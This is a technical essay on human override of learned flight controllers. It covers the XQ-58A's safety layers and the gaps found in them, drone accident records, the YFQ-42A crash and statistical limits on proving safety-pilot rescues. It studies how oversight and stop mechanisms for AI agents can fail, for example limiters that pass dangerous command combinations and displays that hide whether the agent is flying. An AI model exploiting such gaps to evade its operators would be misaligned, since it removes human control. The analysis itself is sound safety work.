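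The team used three layers of protection. The first was on the aircraft, where the agent was automatically disabled if it exceeded speed or altitude limits, and command limiters clipped each of its commands to a permitted range. The second was the agents themselves, which were trained to stay within the limits and were to disable themselves if they went outside them. The third was the test procedures. The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to if any abort limit was exceeded, and the team's briefings covered unsafe things the agent might do.

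The second layer deserves less confidence than the other two. Training only makes a breach less likely, and the agent may be unable to disable itself if its software freezes.

Several people and systems could stop the agent or ask for a stop:

| Who or what | Means of stopping the agent | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Switching off autonomy mode | Aircraft's state; whether autonomy mode was on; reason for an automatic disable |
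| Autonomy operator | Disabling the agent | Agent's status and commands; whether it was in control |
| Automatic disable | Disconnecting the agent at a limit | Speed and altitude, among other values |
| Agent | Disabling itself | Aircraft's state and limits |
| Test conductor | Calling an abort by voice | Reports from the others |
| Chase pilot | Warning by voice | Direct view of the weather and nearby aircraft |

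The autonomy operator, who also loaded the agent's tasks, therefore knew more about the agent than the remote pilot did, but only the remote pilot could fly the aircraft.

After the agent was disabled, an automatic transition manoeuvre brought roll and pitch to zero and steadied the aircraft at its current speed before the remote pilot got control. This avoids most of the difficulty of hand flying over a delayed link, and nobody has to match the position of a ground stick to the agent's commands.

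Levelling the wings helps the remote pilot, but it also gives the crew of any nearby aircraft something more to be ready for. An Air Force photograph shows a crewed F-15E in formation with the agent-flown XQ-58A. Suppose the two were turning together at 60 degrees of bank, 500 feet apart, and the XQ-58A, on the inside of the turn, suddenly levelled its wings. The F-15E would still be accelerating towards the XQ-58A's path at about 56 feet per second squared and would reach it in a little over 4 seconds. Its crew could see this and stop turning, but they would have to do so quickly.

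### Three gaps found before the flight

Before the flights, the test team applied Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that Hobbs and colleagues used for their formation test. The team held three sessions of four, five and two days, including some training. The first session covered only the aircraft, and the other two added the agent. The team treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protection around it could handle every situation. This assumption is demanding but useful, because nobody can fully predict the agent.

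The first gap was that the command limiters checked the size of each command separately, so a dangerous combination of permitted commands could get through. For example, an agent could roll to 80 degrees at a permitted rate and then command 1 g, the load of ordinary level flight, without triggering the limiters. At that bank, 1 g supports only 17 per cent of the aircraft's weight, and the aircraft would drop roughly 330 feet in 5 seconds.

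The limiters also had no record of earlier commands, and Bowers and Thomas warn that growing oscillations were possible. If the limiters allowed 1 g either side of level flight and the agent's swings started at 0.1 g and doubled each time, the first four swings, up to 0.8 g, would pass unchanged. The fifth, at 1.6 g, would be cut to 1 g, and the aircraft would keep swinging between the limits. Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, which is closer to the safety filters described earlier than to a limit on each command.

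The second gap concerned the automatic disable, whose altitude and speed limits the team could not easily change. The only way to test it in the air was to fly the aircraft past the real limits, so if it had failed, the aircraft would already have been outside its safe range. With an adjustable limit, the team could have set a false floor several thousand feet above the real one and flown through it, with plenty of height left if the disable failed. Bowers and Thomas recommend adjustable limits and involving testers earlier in the design.

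The third gap, which affected the remote pilot most, was the lack of any direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The pilot could see whether autonomy mode was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. If the aircraft was flying straight and level, the agent might be holding that course or might not be in control at all. A pilot who expected the agent to turn before the edge of the range could wait too long to override it. Hobbs and colleagues worried that a fault might make a display show the wrong pilot in control. The XQ-58A's display could leave the remote pilot unsure whether the agent was in control even when it was working correctly.

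The autonomy operator could tell the pilot by voice whether the agent was flying, but the pilot would then depend on the operator to pay attention and call out clearly at the right moment. Bowers and Thomas want the remote pilot to have an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

They conclude that the three layers were effective but imperfect, and that the aircraft's own safety mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem. The aircraft's design was fixed by then, so the team could cover gaps only by adding or changing test procedures, which tends to be heavy-handed. They therefore recommend doing the analysis during design. The team had no comparable test without the analysis, so how much it reduced the risk is hard to judge, but it did find gaps in a system that was about to fly, before an agent could expose them.

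### Small drones and the hand-held transmitter

University groups and research agencies often test learned controllers on small drones. The remote pilot typically stands outside, keeps the aircraft in sight and holds a transmitter much like a hobbyist's. Its joysticks move the control surfaces with very little automation in between, and a switch can select either the pilot's commands or the learned controller's.

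The safety mode on NASA's E1, described earlier, was a comparable fallback. It did not use the model that the software was building in flight, so errors in that model could not affect it. It also relied entirely on the pilot's skill, because nothing in that mode corrected a wrong stick movement.

A pilot on the ground has difficulty judging what a small aircraft is doing. At 500 metres, a drone with a 2-metre wingspan looks about half as wide as the full moon, and the pilot may not be able to tell whether it is banking towards them or away. When the drone flies towards the pilot, its left is the pilot's right, so a pilot in a hurry can easily move the stick the wrong way.

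The time available depends more on height than on speed. A drone that starts a 45-degree dive 60 metres up, at 20 metres a second, loses about 14 metres of height a second. Pulling out takes about 4 metres, assuming a net 3 g, so the pilot has about 4 seconds to take over. In the fighter dive described earlier, the pull-out used a large part of the height. Here the takeover uses nearly all of it, so a faster reaction from the pilot helps much more than a harder pull.

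A safety pilot on the ground may need to react quickly to a controller like the interception policy described earlier, which sometimes turned back aggressively after passing its target. Such a turn could look like a loss of control, so a good precaution is to switch the controller off as soon as the aircraft passes the target.

A small drone needs fewer safeguards than a fighter because little is lost if it crashes in an empty field. The transmitter is still an incomplete safeguard, since the drone can fly out of sight or out of radio range, where even a skilled pilot can't save it.

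### Accidents with remote and external pilots

Most of the accident evidence on flying from the ground comes from military drones, which were controlled by conventional software. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the FAA, sorted US Army, Navy and Air Force accidents into human factors, maintenance, aircraft and unknown causes. An accident could belong to more than one group.

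In a 2005 paper on the same data, Williams reports that human factors played a part in 21 to 68 per cent of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, electromechanical failure was a more common cause than human error, so a remote pilot with perfect judgement would still have lost many of these aircraft. Williams also found that the systems differed so much that each had its own kinds of accidents, and that analysing the controls, displays and procedures could have anticipated many of them. The gaps on the XQ-58A fit this finding, since the team discovered them by that kind of analysis.

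Landing by hand seems to have been the hardest job. The Army's Hunter had an external pilot, who stood near the runway with a control box and watched the aircraft directly. Of its accidents that involved human factors, 47 per cent happened during landing, and another 20 per cent involved a mistake by the external pilot at take-off. These percentages could come from as few as 15 accidents, seven on landing and three on take-off, so they are not precise. The Pioneer, which also used an external pilot, had a disproportionate number of accidents as well.

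This evidence is more than twenty years old, and automatic landing has since replaced many pilots at this task. It still applies to small research drones, and to any larger aircraft whose last fallback is a person flying by hand from the ground. Landing from the ground just after switching off a misbehaving controller is close to the worst case in these records, so a test team could easily overestimate how reliable even a pilot with years of experience will be.

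Drones do not always crash more often than crewed aircraft. As the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper fleet gained experience, its rate of serious accidents developed much like those of five crewed types, while a sixth, the F-16, had a considerably higher rate. But the MQ-9 is a slow aircraft in routine service, so its record is weak evidence about a new jet flown by an agent. Crew errors contributed to a substantial share of accidents in both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and many of those errors were in basic skills.

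### The collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A. Each has two levels of software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying, while mission autonomy software, the "AI pilot", directs the flight software and carries out manoeuvres from a human operator's basic instructions. Public descriptions do not make clear how much of the mission software is learned.

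*GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (General Atomics, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A's mission software was switched on from a ground console in February 2026. A human autonomy operator then sent commands to the aircraft for more than four hours. The job resembles that of the XQ-58A's autonomy operator, but four hours is a long shift for an air-combat test, and research on vigilance suggests rotating the operator.

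Anduril gives its operator even less direct control. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*, Jason Levin, a senior vice president at the company, says that nobody flies the YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle behind the scenes, and that nobody will in any of its tests. The aircraft follows a mission plan, controls its own throttle and returns to land when the operator presses a button. Levin describes the operator as "on the loop" but not in it. Janes reports that the operator also launched the first flight with a button and that the aircraft landed on its own. AVweb's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Takes First Flight* describes photographs of two L-29 chase planes beside the aircraft.

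On such an aircraft, a human override means ordering a different behaviour, such as a return to base. The flight software then has to recover the aircraft, which is the last of the five conditions for a rescue and would otherwise be the pilot's job. This removes the hand-flown landings that caused trouble for the Hunter, and link delay matters less because the operator makes no quick corrections. This kind of override works well if the mission software fails but the flight software is sound. If the flight software is at fault, the override only sends it another command, unless the aircraft has an independent backup.

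Changing the mission software in flight is also a kind of handover. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) reports that the aircraft took off, flew to a set point, and began its test tasks there under Shield AI's software. The aircraft used both companies' software on the same flight. In this design, the flight software is the sensible fallback, because an operator who switches off one unproven mission program should not have to rely on another.

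In early April 2026, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, who were neither engineers nor test pilots, flew several YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards. The exercise concerned logistics and operating procedures. It suggests that an operator can supervise the aircraft with less piloting skill than a traditional safety pilot needs, but a less skilled operator may also be slower to recognise that a strange manoeuvre is dangerous.

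### The crash of 6 April 2026

That same week, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says that the aircraft was a total loss, that nobody was hurt, and that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying by 21 May, after about six weeks.

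The error was therefore in the flight software, and public accounts do not connect it with the "AI pilot". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype. Test plans for learned agents usually treat the autopilot as the trusted fallback when the agent fails. But a new aircraft's autopilot may have flown very little and may need its own fallback.

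No public account describes an attempt by a remote operator to save the aircraft. It would have been difficult in any case, because few tests leave less room to recover than a take-off. In an invented example, an aircraft sinking at 50 feet a second from 250 feet would reach the ground in 5 seconds. The regulators' allowance of 2 to 4 seconds, plus the link delay, would leave very little of that time to recover.

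Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* reports that the company said its procedures and safeguards had worked as intended. This is fair with regard to people's safety, since nobody was under the aircraft when it came down. But the safeguards did not save the aircraft, and uncrewed tests need separate records of harm to people and loss of aircraft.

### With or without a pilot on board

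A pilot on board sees and feels more than one on the ground, does not need a radio link, and can sometimes use controls that bypass the failed software. In a crash like the one in April, the pilot might fly the aircraft away from the ground by hand, or might die. The choice between a crewed and an uncrewed test depends on how many more failures a person on board would catch and how much harm the missed ones would do.

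Let B be the chance that a pilot on board rescues the aircraft after a dangerous failure, and G the chance that a remote pilot does. Let A be the cost of losing the aircraft, L the cost of losing the crew, and e the chance that a crash kills them. The expected cost of each such failure is

(1 − B) × (A + eL) with a crew on board

(1 − G) × A with a remote pilot

so the uncrewed test is better when

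eL / A > (B − G) / (1 − B)

With invented values of 0.8 for B and 0.5 for G, the right-hand side is 1.5. The remote pilot loses two and a half times as many aircraft, but if ejection seats save the crew in four out of five crashes, the uncrewed test is still the better choice when the crew's lives count for more than 7.5 aircraft. This condition is easy to meet for a cheap drone. For a prototype worth many millions, the choice depends on how much a team values a life, and a team that refuses to trade lives for hardware will choose the remote pilot regardless of B and G.

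An uncrewed aircraft also allows tests that nobody should fly in person, such as a new agent's first manoeuvres close to the ground. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, made a related argument in its defence. He said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash validated accepting risk in acquisition and testing instead of in operations. He has an obvious interest in presenting the loss as useful, but his argument is reasonable where only hardware is at risk, provided the team learns something from each aircraft it loses.

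The formula leaves out people on the ground and in other aircraft, for whom a lower chance of rescue is worse. Flying over an empty range keeps that danger small, but the programme is moving towards flights with people nearby. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports such flights for the YFQ-44A, and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports them for the FQ-42A. The fighter pilots accept some of the risk that a safety pilot on board would have taken, but they have no override switch unless the team gives them one.

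Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that the aircraft fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Disabling an agent does not call back a missile that the aircraft has already fired, so a person has to be able to stop the firing beforehand.

A programme can also use both arrangements in turn. The agents that flew the uncrewed XQ-58A had first flown the X-62A, where safety pilots and long-proven trips could catch their early mistakes. The first stage should expose most of the agents' faulty behaviour, but it will miss faults in the connection between the agent and the new aircraft, such as a display that leaves the remote pilot unsure whether the agent is flying.

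## What the record shows about rescues

A rescue is a takeover that prevents probable harm. To show that one happened, an investigator has to establish that the controller failed dangerously, that a human took control, and that someone or something would probably have been harmed otherwise. The last point is the hardest to establish because nobody sees what would have happened without the takeover, so someone has to estimate what the controller would have done next.

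### Which takeovers count

Pilots take control from a learned controller for many reasons, and few of them are dramatic.

| Why the controller stopped flying | Was harm likely otherwise? | Is it a rescue? |
|---|---|---|
| The test point was over | No | No |
| The pilot preferred to fly | No | No |
| The pilot had a doubt and took no chances | Usually not | No |
| A safety trip disconnected the controller | Sometimes | Only in part |
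| The pilot stopped a dangerous failure | Yes | Yes, if the aircraft then recovers |

A precautionary takeover can be the right decision without being a rescue. In the earlier example of strange-looking test points, 499 of every 500 such takeovers were unnecessary. A team that counted them all as rescues would credit its safety pilots with preventing hundreds of accidents that would not have happened anyway.

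In a safety trip, the monitor meets the first three conditions (noticing, deciding and transferring control), but the pilot still has to recover the aircraft. A difficult recovery after a trip is therefore evidence about the pilot's flying but not about the pilot's vigilance.

A success rate also needs the failures that nobody stopped:

rescue rate = rescues / dangerous failures that reached the human

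Accident reports cover the worst of the missing cases, such as the Tempe crash, but both they and the military drone statistics leave out crashes that people prevented. Failures that end harmlessly by luck also go uncounted unless an engineer searches the flight data for moments when the aircraft exceeded a limit and nobody acted.

If the agent's weights are frozen, engineers can estimate what would have happened without the takeover. They can load the aircraft's recorded state at the moment of takeover into a simulator and run it a hundred times with the agent still in control, slightly varying the wind and sensor noise. If 90 of the runs end in harm, the takeover counts as 0.9 of a rescue. If one takeover is estimated at 0.9, another at 0.6 and eight more at 0.02 each, the total is about 1.7 rescues, which is more accurate than counting all ten takeovers as rescues.

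This method can mislead if the simulator lacks whatever made the agent fail in the air. If the cause was a sensor delay that the simulator omits, the agent will fly safely in the reruns and a real rescue will look unnecessary. For a controller that learns in flight, the team would also have to record what it had learned by the time the pilot took over.

### The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale

Test pilots have long had standard scales for rating an aircraft's handling and the pilot's workload, but not for rating what a pilot's intervention prevents. Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed such a scale in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). He defines an intervention as an action that deals with a threat or an undesired state of the aircraft by overriding the automation or doing something it has failed to do. The evaluator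 answers a few yes-or-no questions to reach a whole-number rating.

| Score | What the pilot avoided | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Inconvenience with no effect on safety | Normal |
| 3 or 4 | Minor damage or minor injury | Abnormal |
| 5 or 6 | Major damage to the aircraft, serious injury or death | Emergency |

In each pair, the odd number means the pilot followed an existing procedure, and the even number means the pilot adapted a procedure or improvised one.

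The scale grades the harm avoided, which test reports on rescues tend to leave out. Scores of 5 and 6 correspond fairly closely to rescues from serious accidents. But a score is only as accurate as the evaluator's judgement of what would have happened without the intervention, and the scale includes no method for estimating that. Joslin wants somebody to check each intervention afterwards because, as he explains in Defense Acquisition Magazine, a pilot can also intervene wrongly and reduce the safety margin. Simulator reruns could be part of that check.

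The scale does not record a pilot's failure to intervene when intervention was needed. If the pilot took no action, the chart leads to a normal condition without consequences. A team could therefore get perfect scores for years while its safety pilots missed half of the failures. Average scores can also mislead, because a crew that avoids a crash by improvising gets a 6 and a crew that avoids the same crash with a checklist gets a 5.

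Joslin recommends the scale for test flights, but its first published trial used voluntary reports from pilots. *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes how he scored 35 of these reports and gave most of them high scores. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a 2026 workshop talk on the same work, he described the results slightly differently, reporting scores from 1 to 5 and a roughly even split between emergency and normal interventions. He explained that he had no access to flight-test reports, many of which are proprietary. Instead, he found 139 voluntary reports through a keyword search and kept the 35 in which a pilot had intervened in an automated task, none of which concerned artificial intelligence.

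One scoring rule accounts for some of the high scores. Joslin gives the top score, 5, to any intervention that occurs during take-off, departure, approach or landing, or that involves a possible collision or an unusual attitude. One pilot's instruments showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway, and correcting this scored 5. Another pilot was flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the American limit is 250, and slowing down scored 1. Both scores seem sensible, but under this rule a needless takeover on approach would also score 5.

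The voluntary reports also come from pilots who intervened in time and survived. They show that people do rescue automated aircraft, sometimes from serious danger, but not how often people fail to, because pilots who noticed the problem too late are missing from the reports.

### Takeovers without danger

The 200 hours of automated flight described earlier show how much the reasons for a takeover matter. Wang and colleagues had data on the number and timing of disengagements, which their test crew used when rating trust. But they did not publish a count of interventions, so no rescue rate can be calculated for the campaign.

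Their account of taxiing describes takeovers that involved no danger. The system accelerated and braked more gently than a human driver, so when the test had nothing to do with taxiing, the pilot sometimes preferred to taxi by hand. The engineers saw the system as working as designed, but the pilot took over out of impatience. Under Joslin's definition, this is not an intervention because there was no threat, though a simple count of disengagements would still include it.

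Take-off raises the opposite problem. Some of the system's nose-down movements after lift-off were safe but caused distrust. If a pilot had disconnected the system during one of them, the critical-phase rule would have put the takeover in the same class as preventing a crash. Only the later check of whether the pilot was right could have removed it from the list.

### No takeovers in the X-62A's dogfights

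The Air Force says that the X-62A's safety pilots never had to use the safety switch in the 2023 dogfights, Kohler reports. The programme made 21 test flights in all and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The Aviationist reports that agents from two programmes had flown the aircraft on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. It is unclear whether the 21 include some of these. The Air Force's statement covers only the dogfights, so it doesn't show whether safety pilots had to use the switch on the other flights.

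It is tempting to read the zero as a sign that the safety arrangement works. A little algebra shows why it is not. Let f be the chance of a dangerous failure in one engagement, and s the chance that the safety pilot then rescues the aircraft. An engagement can go three ways:

- no dangerous failure, with probability 1 − f
- a failure and a rescue, with probability f × s
- a failure and harm, with probability f × (1 − s)

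The chance that n engagements produce neither a rescue nor any harm is

(1 − f)ⁿ

and s has dropped out. A brilliant safety pilot and one who was asleep would leave the same record. The dogfights therefore give no information about how often a takeover would succeed, because no takeover was attempted.

The count of zero does limit how large f, the chance of a dangerous failure in each engagement, is likely to be. If there had been 50 engagements (an invented number), f would be below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that f stayed the same throughout, but the team changed an average of almost 4,800 lines of software per flight. The last flight therefore tested a rather different system from the first, and pooling the flights overstates the evidence.

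The calculation also leaves out the safety trips. A trip could have stopped a dangerous failure before the pilot touched the switch, and Kohler does not mention trips. f is therefore the chance of a failure that gets past the automatic protection and reaches the pilot. The Air Current describes the conditions in which the agents had control as "tightly constrained", which would have lowered f further. This was good practice, but a team learns very little about rescues from a test that prevents failures well.

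The absence of precautionary takeovers is somewhat informative. By the earlier estimate, a safety pilot should take over on almost any real doubt, and two fighters approaching each other head-on should produce some. Either the agents' flying seldom raised doubts, or the pilots tolerated more doubt than the estimate justifies. DARPA's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight supports the first explanation. Asking the pilots after each engagement how close they came to using the switch would have provided more information than the count of zero takeovers.

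None of the five conditions for a rescue was put to the test in these dogfights.

### Five unsuccessful trials on the Citation

Unlike the dogfights, the Cessna Citation trials of 2022 and 2023 included failures. The controller learned in flight, and the team marked five of its 21 trials as unsuccessful. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, a journal article by Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), lists the starting conditions and outcome of each trial. The last column below follows from the dates and order in that list.

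| Trial | Axis | Starting height | What went wrong | When the next trial took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Pitch | 3,650 m | Inverted model; aircraft left normal flight | Same day |
| 4th | Pitch | 3,550 m | Inverted model and inverted commands | Same day |
| 7th | Roll | 2,150 m | Oscillation; poor predictions | Same day |
| 8th | Roll | 2,000 m | Aircraft drifted from level flight | Nine months later |
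| 10th | Roll | 2,800 m | Aircraft drifted from level flight | Same day |

The mark means that the controller's response did not meet the design specifications, not that anyone was in danger. The team passed the first trial, although its response also oscillated. Konatala and colleagues do not say how any trial ended or whether the pilots took over. The omission is understandable, because they limited the work to verifying and validating the controller and left out the interaction between pilot and controller. But whether the pilots took over is the fact that matters most here, and it is missing for the most interesting failures in the public record.

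Konatala and colleagues report that the team used one laptop to engage, disengage and reset the controller, and another to watch its performance live and intervene if something looked abnormal. The aircraft also kept its ordinary controls. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that the standard Citation has a mechanical system worked by the yoke and pedals, and that its autopilot motors move the control cables through clutches. With the experimental system disengaged, the pilots could presumably fly the aircraft as a normal Citation. Either an engineer pressing "disengage" or a pilot grabbing the yoke would have started a takeover.

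Would harm have followed if nobody had acted? The inverted pitch trials come closest. In the simplest form of such a controller, let e be the change in pitch rate that is still needed, G the true effect of the elevator and Ĝ the controller's estimate of it. The controller moves the elevator by

Δδ = e / Ĝ

and the pitch rate changes by G × e / Ĝ. If the estimate is right, this equals e and the error disappears. If Ĝ = −G, the pitch rate changes by −e and the remaining error is

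e − (−e) = 2e

so each correction doubles the error. The real controller also counted elevator movement as a cost, which would have made it gentler, but it would still have pushed the wrong way. In these early trials the team fixed the estimates after about 20 seconds, so the controller had no means of discovering its mistake.

The fourth condition, enough recovery margin, was easy to meet because of the aircraft's height. The journal article gives no pitch angle for these trials, so the 20-degree descent in this example is invented. At 106 metres a second, the starting speed of the second trial, the aircraft would lose about 36 metres of height a second. It would lose 360 metres if the crew needed ten seconds to take over, and about 70 more in a gentle pull-out at a net 1 g. From 3,650 metres, this would leave more than 3,200.

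What would have happened without intervention depends on when the trial would have stopped by itself. In the first successful trial, the controller was in the loop for about 80 seconds. The same hypothetical descent would use up 2,900 metres in that time, and a real one would speed up and perhaps steepen. So the two pitch trials may have been rescues, because a controller left alone until the planned end could have brought the aircraft close to the ground. They may equally have been mild upsets that a crew routinely ended within seconds, and what the team published fits both readings.

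The list of trials shows that the aircraft came out of each one in good order. After four of the five, the team flew another trial on the same day, which required the pilots to trim the aircraft by hand first. The starting heights also hardly changed, with the third trial beginning at the same 3,650 metres as the second. The pilots therefore regained control at some point and recovered the aircraft, so the third and fifth conditions held in the end. It is unknown whether somebody noticed the failure and stopped the trial, or the trial simply ran out.

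Two of the team's checks help explain why the inverted commands were not caught before flight. The team verified on the ground that the controller's commands had the right sign. That check can detect a crossed wire, but in these trials the wrong sign came from an estimate the controller made in flight. The team also searched for the worst plausible aircraft, varying the elevator's effectiveness by up to 10 per cent in either direction, but an estimate with the opposite sign is equivalent to a 200 per cent error.

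The roll failures had a humbler cause. To learn how the aircraft responds, the controller moved the aileron in a standard pattern called a 3211, in which the surface goes one way for three units of time, back the other way for two, and then once each way for one. If the steps are equally large, they add up to

3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1

so the aircraft has rolled further one way than the other when the pattern ends. In pitch a Citation tends to correct this by itself, but in roll it stays banked. The team switched to doublets, which are equal movements each way and add up to zero, and the aircraft was then still level when learning ended. In the tenth trial it drifted off anyway, because the team had also shortened the training phase. All three of these failures were of the slow kind that gives a crew time, and this makes them easier cases for a human than a hardover would be.

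The eleven later successes do not add to the evidence on rescues. Pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps before switching the controller on, so it had to fly an altered aircraft but not respond to a sudden change. The team's fifteen design specifications included tolerating an engine failure and rejecting turbulence, but the team verified neither in this work.

### Earlier aircraft with adaptive controllers

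Konatala and colleagues trace self-learning flight control back beyond the Citation to the X-15, a rocket aircraft of the 1960s. The third X-15 carried a system that adjusted its own gains, which set how strongly it responded to an error. It raised them until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then lowered them. The system used a fixed rule in analogue electronics and was much simpler than a neural network, but its behaviour in flight depended on what had just happened, which is the property that worries people about learned controllers.

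On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls and distracted him, and the nose drifted away from the direction of flight. NASA's accident board attributed the drift to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Engineers on the ground had no display of the aircraft's heading, so they did not notice the drift. The X-15 entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered, but the adaptive system then began to oscillate in pitch and did not lower its gains as the air grew denser. The pitching became increasingly violent until the airframe failed.

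The first condition failed here, both in the cockpit and on the ground, and the delay used up the margin that the fourth requires. The board recommended a heading display in the control room, which addresses the first condition. The events after the spin are more troubling for anyone who relies on a human override. Adams was already the pilot, so there was no handover to go wrong, but his stick commands still passed through the adaptive system before reaching the tail, which could leave him without control of the aircraft. Modern designs in which the pilot's commands bypass the learned controller avoid this problem.

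NASA's tests of an F-15B with a neural network ended better. The roll oscillations described earlier, which put the fifth condition at risk, arose when the team deliberately simulated control-surface faults. The engineers therefore knew when each failure began and could remove it, which was not true of the unexpected problems on the Citation. A team that also recorded when the pilot noticed the problem and when the pilot switched the network off would have data on takeovers. The published results describe how the aircraft handled and do not count rescues.

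The Advanced Controls Research Lab at the University of Illinois helped to test an adaptive controller on a Learjet at Edwards. The lab calls these the first flights of this type of controller on a crewed aircraft. On one day the crew made four landings in four attempts, two of them with simulated failures. The controller let pilots fly configurations that the lab describes as "unflyable" without it. After struggling with one of these, a pilot asked the team to switch the controller on so that they could comment.

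In that aircraft, switching the controller off would have been more dangerous than leaving it on. When a learned controller is compensating for damage, a pilot who takes over may have to cope with the damage as well, though accounts of rescues usually assume that the pilot takes over an aircraft a human can fly. The third condition can then be fully met while the fifth has almost no chance of being met. The Learjet flights also show that a team can find out directly what would have followed by flying the same configuration with the controller on and off. This is safe at a good height when the failure is simulated, because the team can remove it at once, but it is not an option when the failure is real.

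### How many rescues would be enough

For the sake of argument, grant that all five unsuccessful Citation trials were dangerous and that a human rescued the aircraft every time. That would be a perfect score. If u is the chance that a rescue fails, five successes in a row have a probability of (1 − u)⁵. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

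Five successful rescues in five attempts could still come from a human who fails almost half the time. The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the run of successes grows.

| Rescues without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The dogfights belong in the first row. If one rescue failed, a team would need 473 attempts to show the 99 per cent success rate in the last row.

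The 45 per cent upper bound for the Citation record is too low, because the formula treats the five cases as independent. The two pitch failures were nearly the same event, with the same inverted estimates on the same day, and the first two roll failures both followed the lopsided 3211 pattern. The five cases therefore have about three separate causes. Three successes out of three would give an upper bound of 63 per cent.

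Waiting for failures to occur naturally is impractical. If one test point in 1,000 produced a dangerous failure that reached the pilot, collecting 299 such failures would take about 299,000 test points. At 17 test points per flight, the rate in the missile-evasion tests, that is about 17,600 flights, and the software would have changed thousands of times by then. If failures were common enough to give the answer quickly, the tests would be too dangerous to fly.

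Testers can record many automatic recoveries because they can trigger them at will, as they did for the F-16's ground-collision system. A team could test human rescues in a similar way by inserting the hidden faults suggested earlier during real flights, at a safe height, instead of in the simulator. Inserting 299 faults at two per flight would take 150 flights, a large but conceivable programme. Using many pilots and leaving most flights free of inserted faults would help keep the faults unexpected, but would require more flying.

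The alternative is to test the five conditions separately. This demands more of each one. An overall rate of 99 per cent requires each step to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time, since

0.998⁵ ≈ 0.99

and showing 99.8 per cent with the same confidence takes roughly 1,500 successes in a row. For the transfer of control this is easy. Technicians can work the switch 1,500 times on the ground in a day or two, with the software frozen, overloaded or sending nonsense. For recovery it is at least possible in a simulator, provided that each run starts from the bad position in which a late takeover would leave the pilot. For noticing it is close to impossible, because nobody can surprise the same safety pilot 1,500 times.
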